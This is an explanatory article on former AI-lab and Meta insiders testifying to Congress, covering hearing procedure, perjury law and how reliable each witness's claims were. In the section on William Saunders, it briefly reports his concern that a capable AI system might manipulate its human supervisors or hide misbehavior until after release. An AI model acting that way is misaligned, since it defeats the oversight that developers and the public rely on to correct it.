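# Former AI-lab employees as witnesses before Congress and other legislatures

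## How a legislative hearing takes evidence from company insiders

A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable AI systems, and much of what outsiders know about how these companies test and secure their systems comes from the companies themselves. Legislators who want to regulate the industry or investigate its failures therefore need to hear from people who have worked inside it. An insider witness is a current or former employee or director of an AI company who gives evidence to a legislature. Between 2021 and 2026, committees of the US Congress heard from several former employees, a former board member and company representatives. The New York City Council held a similar hearing in October 2026.

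In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways in which Congress oversees government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress itself examines a sample of an agency's activities. In "fire alarm" oversight, citizens and interest groups use established procedures to report problems, which Congress then looks into. The Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, describes this model in its handbook for committees, the *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), and adds that the handbook's lessons generally apply to private companies too. Unlike agencies, AI companies do not defend a budget before Congress every year, so an employee who comes forward plays much the same role as a fire alarm.

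Five technical terms recur in the testimony. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. An evaluation is a structured test of an AI model's abilities or behavior. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

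### From the invitation to the transcript

A witness needs an invitation from the committee to testify. Before the chair sends one, committee staff look for candidates and often interview them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide to arranging witnesses. Committees generally try to cover a range of views, but they may invite people from one side only. In the Senate, if most of the minority party's members on a committee ask in time, they can call their own witnesses on at least one day of the hearing. They seldom invoke this rule formally, because the two parties usually agree on the witness list. A committee may also invite a celebrity to attract press coverage.

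Most people accept an invitation to testify. If someone declines, a committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Some committees leave that decision to the chair and the senior minority member, while others require a majority vote. Wilfully defying a subpoena is a misdemeanour punishable by a fine and up to a year in prison, but Congress cannot prosecute it and instead refers the case to the Justice Department. The Congressional Research Service points out that even a conviction does not necessarily produce the missing information. Either chamber can also ask a federal court to order the witness to comply, though only the Senate has a statute expressly providing for such a suit. A subpoenaed witness still has the constitutional right to refuse self-incriminating testimony. What a former employee's confidentiality contract permits is a separate legal question.

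The witness then writes a statement. Senate rules require it at least a day before the hearing, and individual committees usually set a deadline of 24 to 72 hours beforehand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Committees seldom limit the statement's length, so it is often fuller than the spoken testimony, which is a summary, commonly of five minutes.

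Committee members then question the witnesses. House rules give each member five minutes with each witness. Senate rules set no limit, though several Senate committees have adopted one. Members often alternate between the parties in order of seniority, using questions their staff have drafted. The short turns leave little time to pursue an evasive answer.

Members can also send written questions afterwards, which helps when a witness does not have a figure ready. In July 2023 Senator Josh Hawley asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, how large a stake Google held in the company. Amodei could not remember the exact figure, suspected it was in the "low double digits" and said he would need to follow up, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Hawley then cited a press figure of $300 million for at least 10 percent, and Amodei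 agreed that it sounded broadly correct.

Senate committees must put a transcript or recording of a public hearing online within 21 business days. The printed volume can take much longer. It may include witnesses' written answers, as well as letters and testimony from people who never appeared in person, so an insider can get an account into the record without attending the hearing.

### Oaths and false statements

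Any senator may administer an oath, but most Senate committees rarely ask for one at hearings on proposed laws. They do so more often at investigative and confirmation hearings. At the July 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was chairing, asked the witnesses to stand and swear "in accordance with the custom of our Committee". The official record notes the oath in brackets, while *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) includes its wording, a promise to tell the whole truth and nothing but the truth.

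Lying to a committee can be a crime with or without the oath. Two statutes matter here, and the Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) sets out what a prosecutor has to prove under each:

| | Perjury (18 U.S.C. § 1621) | False statements (18 U.S.C. § 1001) |
|---|---|---|
| Oath | Required | Not required |
| State of mind | The witness wilfully states something he or she does not believe | The speaker knows the statement is false and intends to deceive |
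| Importance | The statement must be material | The statement must be material |
| Setting in Congress | Sworn testimony before a committee with a quorum present | Committee investigations and reviews, including written answers |
| Usual maximum prison term | Five years | Five years |

A statement is "material" if it could naturally influence the body that hears it, whether or not it did. The quorum is normally two members in the House and one in the Senate, and those members must be in the room when the witness makes the false statement. An interview with staff alone therefore cannot normally lead to a perjury charge, although the false-statement law appears to cover such interviews.

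Neither law covers every inaccurate or incomplete answer. A false answer that results from confusion or faulty memory is not perjury, and neither is an answer that is true but misleading. The rule on misleading answers comes from a case in which a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing asked a man named Bronston whether he had ever held a Swiss bank account. He had, but he replied, truthfully, that his company had once had one. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction and held that the questioner is responsible for noticing the evasion and asking again. Silence is even harder to punish, because a prosecutor who charges concealment under the false-statement law has to show that the person had a legal duty to disclose. A company witness who leaves out an embarrassing test result that nobody asks about has probably broken neither law.

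Committees cannot prosecute these offences themselves. They can refer a case to the Justice Department, which alone decides whether to prosecute, and the law firm Holland & Knight, in *Submitting a False Statement to Congress*, describes prosecutions for lying to Congress as rare. Committees can still use the threat of prosecution. In July 2019 Nate Sutton, a lawyer for Amazon, told a House subcommittee that the company did not use data from individual sellers to compete with them. His testimony came into doubt only after press reports suggested that employees had done so. Bloomberg Law's *Watching Amazon* recounts that the Judiciary Committee then wrote to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive at the time, and cited both statutes. The committee also pointed to Amazon's written answers, which had made the same claim.

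### Who testifies about a company

Chief executives know the company's plans and can make commitments on its behalf, but they have the most to lose from a damaging answer. Companies also send other current employees, often specialists, to speak for them. Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, represented the company before a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on 4 June 2026. The chair, Andy Ogles, swore in the panel under a committee rule and gave her five minutes to summarise her statement (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Joyce reported that Google had, for the first time, found evidence of criminals using AI to develop a zero-day exploit, an attack on a software flaw for which no fix yet exists. Few people outside Google could have told the subcommittee that. Much of the rest of her statement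 described Google's four-step security framework and its "bold and responsible" approach to AI, so listeners have to separate her evidence from promotion of the company.

A former employee no longer speaks on the company's instructions, but their first-hand knowledge generally ends on their last day at work and covers only the teams and documents they could see. Former directors know what executives told the board, which can be revealing when it differs from what staff knew, but they may have seen little of the daily work. Outside evaluators, who test a company's models without being part of the company, can describe their own results, which are limited by the access the developer gave them.

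Some witnesses fall between these groups. Chris Meserole sat beside Joyce as head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. He said he had not come to advocate particular policies. He works for none of the developers, but his organisation depends on them, so he was hardly an independent check on Joyce.

### The hearing of July 2023

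Before committees turned to former staff of the AI companies, they mostly heard from industry leaders and well-known academics. On 25 July 2023, for example, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley held a hearing in the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The witnesses were Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two professors of computer science, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Seven companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House a few days earlier, and Blumenthal wanted material for "real laws, enforceable laws".

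Amodei asked for rigorous safety tests before companies release any new model, including tests by third parties and by national security experts in government. Bengio wanted licences for developers, independent audits and research into defences against rogue AI. Russell proposed that the government force companies to withdraw systems that break certain rules, and that a kill switch shut down any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. He expected these withdrawals to push companies to understand their products, since a company that could not fix a system might go out of business.

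The senators learned much less about what happened inside the companies. When Hawley brought up the pay of Kenyan contractors who had screened violent and sexual material for OpenAI's ChatGPT, he was relying on that day's *Wall Street Journal*, and nobody from OpenAI was there to answer. Amodei replied that he could not speak for other companies and described Anthropic's own contractors, most of whom he believed worked in the United States and Canada. Blumenthal mentioned a company that had used graduate students to test for biological dangers, whereas Anthropic had used leading experts. Amodei did not want to "call out" any company. An executive's reluctance to criticize competitors is understandable, but as a result the only witness who worked in the industry described only his own firm.

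Amodei was also a former OpenAI employee, as he confirmed when Hawley asked. The hearing's clearest opportunity for an insider's account of OpenAI came when Hawley brought up press reports that Amodei had left partly over Microsoft's funding of the company. Hawley told Amodei he could comment if he wished, but moved on to Google's investment in Anthropic before Amodei replied.

Later in the afternoon, Blumenthal observed that AI companies seemed to have no duty to report a dangerous discovery, so an alarming incident could remain "entirely undisclosed". All three witnesses favoured a reporting requirement. Without one, a committee would learn about such an incident only if the company chose to disclose it or somebody who had been there spoke up.

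### What a witness saw, heard and expects

Testimony mixes claims that need different kinds of checking. Some are direct observations of what the witness saw or did at the company. Amodei, for example, told senators that Anthropic had briefed US officials on its study of how AI could help people misuse biology. Others are second-hand accounts from colleagues, published reports or the press. Russell said that an official at the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, had heard from about nine other people that a technology platform had courted researchers and then backed out. Witnesses also forecast what AI systems or companies will do. Amodei saw a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems would supply all the missing steps in making a biological weapon.

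The three can follow one another within a few sentences. Amodei first reported that the AI tools of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably", then gave his forecast, which he called a straightforward extrapolation. Anthropic's test records could confirm or refute the finding but not the forecast, which also depends on how fast the models improve. Amodei would have risked prosecution if he had invented the test result, but an honest forecast is not a crime if it turns out to be wrong.

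Russell had negotiated over data for three years with one large platform company, which withdrew at the end. After the official's remark, he concluded that the platforms habitually appear open to research and then end the collaboration just before it starts. He had experienced this only once himself and otherwise relied on what the official and other researchers told him, so a committee that wanted to rely on the wider pattern would have had to find those people. Russell also believed that the platforms knew how their algorithms affected public opinion, but he had never obtained the data that would show it and instead cited "the Facebook revelations from a few years ago".

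## Former Facebook and Meta employees who brought internal documents, 2021 and 2025

The "revelations" Russell cited were most likely those of Frances Haugen, who left Facebook in 2021 with thousands of pages of its internal documents. The company renamed itself Meta later that year, and more of its former staff testified at two Senate hearings in 2025. Meta also builds AI models, but most of this evidence concerns social media and virtual reality, so it is a precedent for testimony about AI safety rather than an example of it. Unlike Russell, senators at these hearings had records in which the company's staff had written down what they knew or planned.

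### Frances Haugen, October 2021

Haugen worked at Google, Pinterest and Yelp before joining Facebook in 2019 as lead product manager for civic misinformation. She later worked on counterespionage. On 5 October 2021 she told a Senate Commerce subcommittee that Facebook's products harmed children and stoked division, and that its leaders knew how to make them safer but put profits first. She also accused the company of misleading the public about its child safety research, how well its AI systems worked and its part in spreading extreme messages, according to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023).

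According to EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021), Haugen gave documents to Congress and the *Wall Street Journal* and filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors.

In August 2021 Blumenthal and Senator Marsha Blackburn had already written to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to ask how Instagram, the company's photo-sharing app, protected teenagers. Blumenthal considered the answers evasive. Five days before Haugen appeared, Facebook's global head of safety, Antigone Davis, told the subcommittee that the leaked research was "not a bombshell". Facebook had published two of the studies and maintained that the *Journal* had got the story wrong.

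Blackburn could now compare those two studies with others that Facebook had not published. According to figures she read out, 66 percent of teenage girls on Instagram and 40 percent of boys experienced negative social comparison, and 52 percent of the girls affected blamed images related to beauty. Facebook could hardly dismiss its own findings as an outsider's guess, but it could still dispute what they meant, because the figures did not measure how many teenagers would compare themselves unfavourably without Instagram.

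Haugen sometimes went further than the research. She testified that 5 to 6 percent of 14-year-olds admitted both that they had lost control of their use and that it was materially harming their health or schoolwork, and added that the true share was probably far higher. The higher share was her own inference, though a plausible one, since people often fail to recognise an addiction.

Haugen's broadest charge, that Facebook consistently chose profit over safety, is harder to establish from research reports because it concerns what managers decided and why. Blumenthal said that Facebook had ignored its own researchers' proposal to stop recommending accounts known to encourage dangerous body comparison. An ignored proposal is better evidence for her charge than a survey, but it doesn't show why managers ignored it. Haugen also described a company where "the metrics make the decision", which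 suggests that some harmful choices came from staff working to meet targets rather than from a deliberate decision to put profit over safety.

According to *Whistleblower to Senate*, a news report of the hearing, Facebook contended that press coverage mischaracterised its research, and its spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that Haugen had not worked on child safety or Instagram and had "no direct knowledge of the topic". His objection would have been serious if she had testified from memory alone. It matters less for findings written by Facebook's own researchers, but it applies to her interpretation of them.

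Any company can say its research has been mischaracterised when an employee chooses which documents to take. Checking that claim requires the rest of the research, which Facebook held. Blumenthal complained that the company had refused to release more documents or even to tell senators when it might decide whether to release them.

His staff ran one check independently of Haugen and Facebook. They created an account for a fictitious teenager interested in extreme dieting, and Instagram recommended more content glorifying eating disorders. This showed that Instagram could make such recommendations to a teenager, but one account is not enough to measure how often real teenagers receive them.

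### Sarah Wynn-Williams, April 2025

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, was Facebook's director of global public policy. She worked there from 2011 until the company fired her in 2017, and arranged meetings between Zuckerberg and world leaders. On 9 April 2025 she told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Hawley that executives had worked with the Chinese Communist Party to enter the Chinese market and had lied to Congress about it. Wynn-Williams (2025) noted in her written testimony that she had also filed complaints with the SEC and the Justice Department, and a shareholder resolution asking Meta's board to investigate.

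Wynn-Williams gave the subcommittee internal documents, and Hawley, the chairman, displayed meeting notes, chats and an email with the employees' names blacked out. The committee kept the names, so it knew whom it might question. Most listeners heard only the passages Hawley chose to read aloud from the documents Wynn-Williams had chosen to provide. The exchanges below come from Lima-Strong's transcript for Tech Policy Press (2025).

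One set of notes concerned Guo Wengui, a Chinese dissident living in the United States. A Chinese official wanted Facebook to deal with Guo's page, and staff listed options ranging from doing nothing to doing more than the official expected. Facebook took down the profile in April 2017 and made the ban permanent that September. Facebook's general counsel later told a senator under oath that China had not pressed for the ban and that staff had followed regular procedures. The notes are strong evidence of pressure, but they do not prove that it caused the ban, since Facebook might have banned Guo for breaking its rules anyway. Hawley relied on Wynn-Williams to link the pressure to the ban.

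The email about user data was more explicit. In exchange for permission to operate in China, Facebook would "agree to grant the Chinese government access to Chinese user data", including data from Hong Kong. Wynn-Williams went further and said in her written testimony that she had watched executives decide to give the party access to Americans' data as well. Under questioning from Hawley, she said that Facebook had considered placing servers in China, where American and Chinese data would be mixed, and that this could "potentially" expose Americans. She also acknowledged that China did not have access to American data through a cable Meta had built between the two countries, because Congress had stepped in. The passages read aloud are evidence of a plan to hand over Chinese users' data. Her account of how the servers would work and a security engineer's written objection described a risk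 to Americans' data, not a transfer that had taken place.

Her account of the censorship tools was also stronger in some parts than in others. In the chat that Hawley displayed, employees proposed a first test in which Facebook would identify and block traffic from China, and one of them called it a "good way to build trust". Wynn-Williams described another tool that sent any post with more than 10,000 views to a reviewer called the chief editor. She first said that Facebook had activated these view counters in Hong Kong and Taiwan. When Blumenthal asked about the extent of the chief editor's powers, she answered that the company had "planned" to cover both places and that this was her understanding. None of the passages read aloud settles whether Facebook did this or only planned it.

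Blumenthal also asked her about Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony. Zuckerberg had told a senator that, because China had blocked Facebook since 2009, the company could not know "exactly how the government would seek to apply its laws". Wynn-Williams called this inaccurate, because Facebook had by then negotiated with Chinese officials for four years. The email makes the answer look at least misleading. Whether it was false depends partly on the word "exactly", and under Bronston a misleading but literally true answer is not perjury.

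Meta's spokesman Ryan Daniels called the testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims", according to Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025). He also said that Zuckerberg's interest in China had been public for over a decade and that Meta did not operate its services there "today". Wynn-Williams replied to an earlier version of this denial by citing an $18 billion business in China and the 2014 launch there of Oculus, Meta's virtual reality brand. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, since a company can earn money from Chinese customers without offering Facebook in China, and Meta's current operations there don't show what it did in 2017 or earlier, the period the documents cover.

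### What she said about Llama

Wynn-Williams made two allegations about AI. The first, from her time at Facebook, was that its staff had briefed Chinese officials on AI and other technologies starting in 2015. She offered the committee documents in which employees set out a "value proposition" for the Chinese Communist Party, including help that would let China rely less on American firms such as Cisco and IBM. The documents could confirm that Facebook made this pitch, but not necessarily what its engineers taught anyone about AI. When Hawley asked whether the AI briefings happened regularly, Wynn-Williams called it "a great area of investigation" for the committee.

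She also alleged that Llama, Meta's family of AI models, had contributed significantly to Chinese systems such as DeepSeek and to military AI. Meta released the first Llama model in 2023, more than five years after she left, so she could not have observed any of this at work. Her answers to senators made that clear, because she described the use of Llama by Chinese researchers and by DeepSeek as widely reported. In her written testimony, however, she drew "a straight line" from the 2015 briefings to Chinese military models based on Llama.

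Her sources do not establish that connection. Meta lets outsiders download Llama, so Chinese researchers could use it without speaking to a Facebook engineer. When reports of military use first appeared, a Meta spokesperson pointed to China's heavy investment in AI and to the many open models available from both countries, according to Roll Call. In answer to a question from Hawley, Wynn-Williams also suggested that a strong Chinese competitor might help Meta present itself as America's open alternative, but she was speculating about Meta's strategy.

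The part of her testimony closest to today's AI industry therefore had the least documentary support. In a July 2026 letter, Hawley wrote that she had testified that Meta "helped China's development of its own AI models", without mentioning that she had relied on published reports (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2026). He asked Meta to identify any fact in her testimony that it disputed, and to explain why, by 14 August.

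### The arbitration order

After Haugen's opening statement in 2021, Blumenthal promised that senators would do anything to stop retaliation against her for her disclosures. Wynn-Williams was already under a legal order when she testified. On leaving Facebook, she had signed a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticising a company, even with public facts. Meta used it to start an arbitration, a private proceeding decided by an arbitrator instead of a judge. According to Wynn-Williams's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arb. Award and Motion for P.I.* (2026), Meta filed the case on 7 March 2025, just before she published her memoir, *Careless People*, and obtained an interim award five days later.

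The order barred her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta. She had not taken part in the hearing because, she told senators, Meta had sent the notice to an email address from 2007. She learned of the order when it arrived at her home. Her lawyers said Meta was threatening to claim $50,000 for each disparaging remark.

Wynn-Williams read the subcommittee a passage arguing that if she could speak to legislators, the exception would "eat the rule", because they or their aides could repeat her criticism in public. She attributed the passage to Meta, but at the end of the hearing Blumenthal established that the arbitrator had written it. She testified anyway, and a week later she submitted further answers in *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (Wynn-Williams, 2025). The subcommittee still received her evidence, but the order made it risky for her to explain or defend it in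 public, while Meta remained free to call it false.

The order is also weak evidence of whether she was right. Hawley wrote in July 2026 that Meta had not obtained a ruling that any of her statements was false, and that the order barred her even from making true statements. By his account, the arbitrator was enforcing a promise not to criticise the company and did not need to check the China documents.

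The two sides disagree about how freely she made that promise. In her complaint, Wynn-Williams (2026) says she signed to keep healthcare cover for herself and two young children, after a life-threatening condition in childbirth. Meta told a court in August 2026 that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026). In her written testimony, she said that Meta had committed in 2018 to give up forced arbitration. Her complaint describes a narrower commitment, which covered sexual harassment claims and non-disparagement terms that stopped staff from discussing unlawful conduct at work.

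She sued Meta over the order on 25 June 2026. *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled on 4 September that she had waited too long, because she had "thoroughly" participated in the arbitration for more than a year before going to court. A ruling on delay does not decide whether a contract can lawfully keep a former employee from speaking to Congress. That question depends on the wider law of confidentiality and retaliation.

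### Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, September 2025

Facebook's objection to Haugen applied less to the two researchers who testified on 9 September 2025, because they had worked on the subject themselves. Jason Sattizahn spent six years at Meta before leaving in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta 'Consistently' Ignores Child Safety, Whistleblowers Testify* (2025). Cayce Savage told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Blackburn that she had worked at Meta from 2019 to 2023 and led research on young people's safety in virtual reality (*Statement of Cayce Savage*, 2025).

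Six past and current Meta researchers went to Congress and federal regulators, accusing the company of suppressing research into the dangers children faced on its virtual reality headsets. They alleged that Meta had deleted or manipulated studies in which children as young as 10 encountered sexual harassment, grooming and violence, according to Inquirer's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). Sattizahn thanked the other five in his opening statement, *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025). Six people are harder to dismiss than one, but because they came forward together, a committee could not treat their accounts as six separate discoveries.

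The most specific allegation concerned an interview in Germany. Sattizahn said a teenage boy told him that strangers using Meta's headsets had sexually propositioned the boy and his younger brother. PBS's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2025), summarising a *Washington Post* account, reports that Sattizahn's supervisor then ordered the recording deleted and that the final report left out the boy's allegation.

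Sattizahn was describing what he observed directly in an interview he conducted. Anyone with the final report could check the omission. The deletion is harder to check because, if he is right, the recording no longer exists. Proof would have to come from other people who were present or from a message in which the supervisor gave the order. Even then, Meta's motive might remain in dispute, since privacy rules can require a company to delete recordings of children.

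Meta spokesperson Dani Lever responded to the allegations in the *Post*. Blackburn asked Sattizahn in writing whether the company's responses had been truthful, and he called them "dishonest, at best" and typical of a public relations playbook he had seen many times (Sattizahn, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*). His experience of that playbook, which may well be real, is not evidence that anyone deleted a particular file.

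Senator Marsha Blackburn and other senators later asked Meta, in a letter her office released, for its research, its internal communications and its policies on such studies. The communications matter most for the German interview, because they might include the order to delete. Similarly, a former AI company employee who claimed that a manager had cut an alarming test result from a safety report would need the original results, the drafts of the report and the messages about the cut.

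## The Senate hearing of September 2024 with former OpenAI, Google and Meta staff

The four insiders who testified to Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee on 17 September 2024 attached no internal company records to their statements. William Saunders attached an open letter that he and other AI company employees had signed, and David Evan Harris attached press articles and research reports. Senators had to rely mainly on what the witnesses remembered, inferred or had heard about events inside the companies.

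The hearing, "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives", was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Senator Blumenthal's office. Hawley said that executives had given the subcommittee "all kinds of rosy predictions" in which they had a financial interest, and that former insiders could start to test those promises. The witnesses then testified under oath. This section takes their spoken testimony from Hendrix's transcript.

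Saunders worked on alignment research at OpenAI for three years and resigned in February 2024. Helen Toner sat on the nonprofit board that governs OpenAI from 2021 until November 2023, according to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*, but was never an employee. During that time she worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group. Margaret Mitchell joined Google in 2016, after working in research at Microsoft, and started its Ethical AI team. Her statement doesn't include the date she left, so it's hard to tell how old her observations were. By 2024 she worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, but she testified in a personal capacity. Harris worked on election interference and responsible AI at Meta from 2018 to 2023.

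Blumenthal said that all four had left their companies over safety. Only Saunders gave that as his reason in his testimony.

### Saunders on security and testing

In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's systems would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. This was the most serious of his direct observations. He did not claim that anyone had stolen a model. He gave no dates or technical description, which may have been prudent in public, but no senator asked when the weaknesses existed or whether OpenAI had fixed them. The company's records of access rights and security repairs could have shown both.

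Saunders said security had suffered because OpenAI had a goal called "maintaining research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they made extra work for researchers. Another former employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had also argued that OpenAI's security was too weak to protect key secrets from foreign actors. OpenAI had fired him that spring, by his account for leaking other information. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

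Saunders said that OpenAI often chose a release date and began promising it to customers before deciding, "subject to office politics", how much safety work to do. He worked there for three years and could have seen this happen, but he named no model and did not say whether he had attended the relevant meetings. His broader charge, that OpenAI repeatedly put speed of deployment ahead of rigor, is his own judgment of such decisions.

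In July 2024, Democratic senators wrote to OpenAI about a *Washington Post* report that it had sped through safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May release date, according to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe*. Saunders had resigned three months before the launch, so he could not have witnessed it from inside the company.

Saunders had also left OpenAI well before it announced the system he called GPT-o1, which it did a few days before the hearing. He told senators that the system had reached gold-medal level in an international computer science competition he had trained for at school, and that it was the first to show "steps towards biological weapons risk". Both claims were second-hand. The biological claim was also narrower than it may have sounded. Saunders said the system could help *experts* plan how to reproduce a *known* threat,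 and he described help for novices as a later, more dangerous stage for which he believed OpenAI was not ready.

Saunders's doubts about OpenAI's readiness came from his own work. Human supervisors train a model by rewarding it when it appears to do the right thing. A sufficiently capable system might find new ways to manipulate those supervisors, or hide its misbehavior until after its release. OpenAI had asked his Superalignment team to develop methods for controlling such systems, and he said the team "had to figure it out as we went along". By the time of the hearing, the team no longer existed. Saunders said its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

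Saunders was speaking partly for other people at OpenAI, but Jan Leike, who had led the team and managed Saunders, had already given his own reasons in public. Blumenthal read out a post in which Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's "core priorities" for some time and that much more of its capacity should go to security, safety and preparing for the next models.

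Saunders also thought it plausible that a company could build AGI in as little as three years. When Blumenthal invited predictions at the end of the hearing, Saunders put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10 percent or more. He added that many people inside OpenAI talked about similar odds, but he named none of them. Three uneventful years would not prove him wrong, since he never said that a catastrophe was likely in that time. The forecast is more useful for explaining why he resigned, as he did not want to work for an organisation that, in his view, was failing to prepare for a risk of that size.

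### Toner on AGI and OpenAI's board

In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), Toner argued that the biggest gap between AI company staff and the public concerned AGI. She said outsiders tended to treat it as science fiction or marketing, while inside the companies it was "an entirely serious goal" that many staff expected to reach in 10 or 20 years, and some in one to three. Many of the same people, she said, thought the technology could be extremely dangerous.

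Her account of what staff believed was largely second-hand and drew on years of contact with researchers and executives. Part of it was easy to check because she quoted company leaders by name. Amodei had estimated a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the bad case as "lights out for all of us".

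These quotations support Toner's point that the belief existed, but they don't show that it was correct. People who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to take jobs building it. Not everyone in the industry accepted the hype. Days before the hearing, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, dismissed making technology seem human as "cheap snake oil and marketing", The Washington Times (2024) reported. Toner said she did not know how long there was to prepare.

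She was more critical of the companies' argument that the science of AI safety was too young for regulation. She paraphrased it as an admission that they could not tell when their systems would become smarter than people and did not know how to stop them from causing massive harm, while profit and competition drove their decisions. She wrote that launch dates at some companies determined how much safety work staff could "cram" in, and asked senators to imagine planning rocket launches that way.

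Toner had also written that her time on the board taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, and she gave two examples:

- OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint deployment safety board to approve releases. In its early days, Microsoft launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval.
- OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event that might have upstaged it. People inside the company later raised concerns that it had been unable to carry out its safety commitments in full.

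Toner was a director at the time of the India launch, but she chose examples that the press had already reported and told senators that she had confidentiality obligations. The GPT-4o launch came after she left, so her account of it was second-hand. In the India case, a partner bypassed a shared process, which is different from OpenAI ignoring its own rules.

Hawley then tried to test an assurance from Altman, who had testified to the subcommittee in 2023. He first reminded Toner that she had accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, and asked her to elaborate. She talked about the deployment safety board and OpenAI's later Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, but did not say what Altman had told the board or why it was wrong.

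Hawley read out Altman's statement that before releasing any new system, OpenAI tested it extensively, brought in outside experts and put robust safety monitoring in place. He asked Toner whether that was accurate in her experience. Toner answered that it was "possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way". She said the important questions were how much testing was enough, who decided, and whether the safety team joined at the start of a project or received a finished product a couple of weeks before launch. She said she was raising these questions about the industry in general, not about a particular incident at OpenAI.

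Toner's answer was probably the most useful of the afternoon. Hawley may have hoped to catch Altman in a false statement, but Toner showed why the assurance was of little use to a legislator even if it was true, because it did not include a number of days, a standard for passing or the name of anyone who could stop a release.

When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she again declined to give a simple answer. She said she had serious concerns if the company's most aggressive predictions about its own progress were right, but was somewhat less concerned if they were wrong, as they might well be.

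### Why safety work did not get people promoted

Mitchell described an incentive problem that would exist even at a company whose executives supported safety. In *Written Testimony for the U.S. Senate Subcommittee*, Mitchell (2024) said Google's executives had treated her team with "kindness and support". But the company rewarded launches with promotions and raises, so staff had little reason to slow down and consider who might be harmed. "You're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist", she wrote. Staff who worked on ethics therefore rose more slowly than their peers and were less likely to reach positions where they could change the rules.

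She responded by turning ethics work into something Google could launch. She and her colleagues invented model cards, short documents that state a model's purpose and compare how well it works for different groups, such as people of different races or ages. Model cards have since become common across the industry. The episode suggests the incentive was real, since she had to design her work around it.

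Harris gave similar evidence about Facebook. Soon after Harris joined, an acquaintance said he avoided teams like Harris's because they could never "show impact" in a performance review. Harris had also heard of staff who had to show that their work had reduced public relations emergencies, which is close to impossible. These stories were second-hand, and Mitchell also relied on friends when she said the problem was common across large technology companies. But her account of Google came from her own career, and Saunders and Toner described the same pressure to launch at OpenAI.

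Mitchell argued on technical grounds that companies did not study their training data closely enough to predict what a model would do. She told Senator Alex Padilla that bakers know what an extra egg does to a cake, but AI developers have no such recipes. In 2015, before she joined Google, she had shown her own system photographs of a huge explosion that wounded dozens of people, and its output described the photographs as great. She attributed this to the cheerful tone of its training data. When she later developed methods to search datasets for problematic content, the work fell "on deaf ears".

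She also doubted Google's claim that one of its models could translate between Bengali and English without being trained on matching sentences in the two languages. She based her doubt on general knowledge of training data and machine translation, and did not claim to have inspected that model's data.

### Harris on voluntary promises and lobbying

Harris wanted laws because he considered voluntary self-regulation "a myth" (*Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, 2024). His main example came from his own time at Facebook. In 2018 the company cut back on viral videos to make time on its platforms "time well spent". Harris said that TikTok then filled the gap, and that Facebook and Instagram later promoted short videos of the same kind to win users back. He had seen the policy from inside, but the effect on TikTok is his interpretation, since TikTok might have grown anyway. In his account,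 the company kept a promise and lost users as a result. The example is therefore stronger evidence for his argument that companies that show restraint lose ground to competitors than for the claim that companies break their word.

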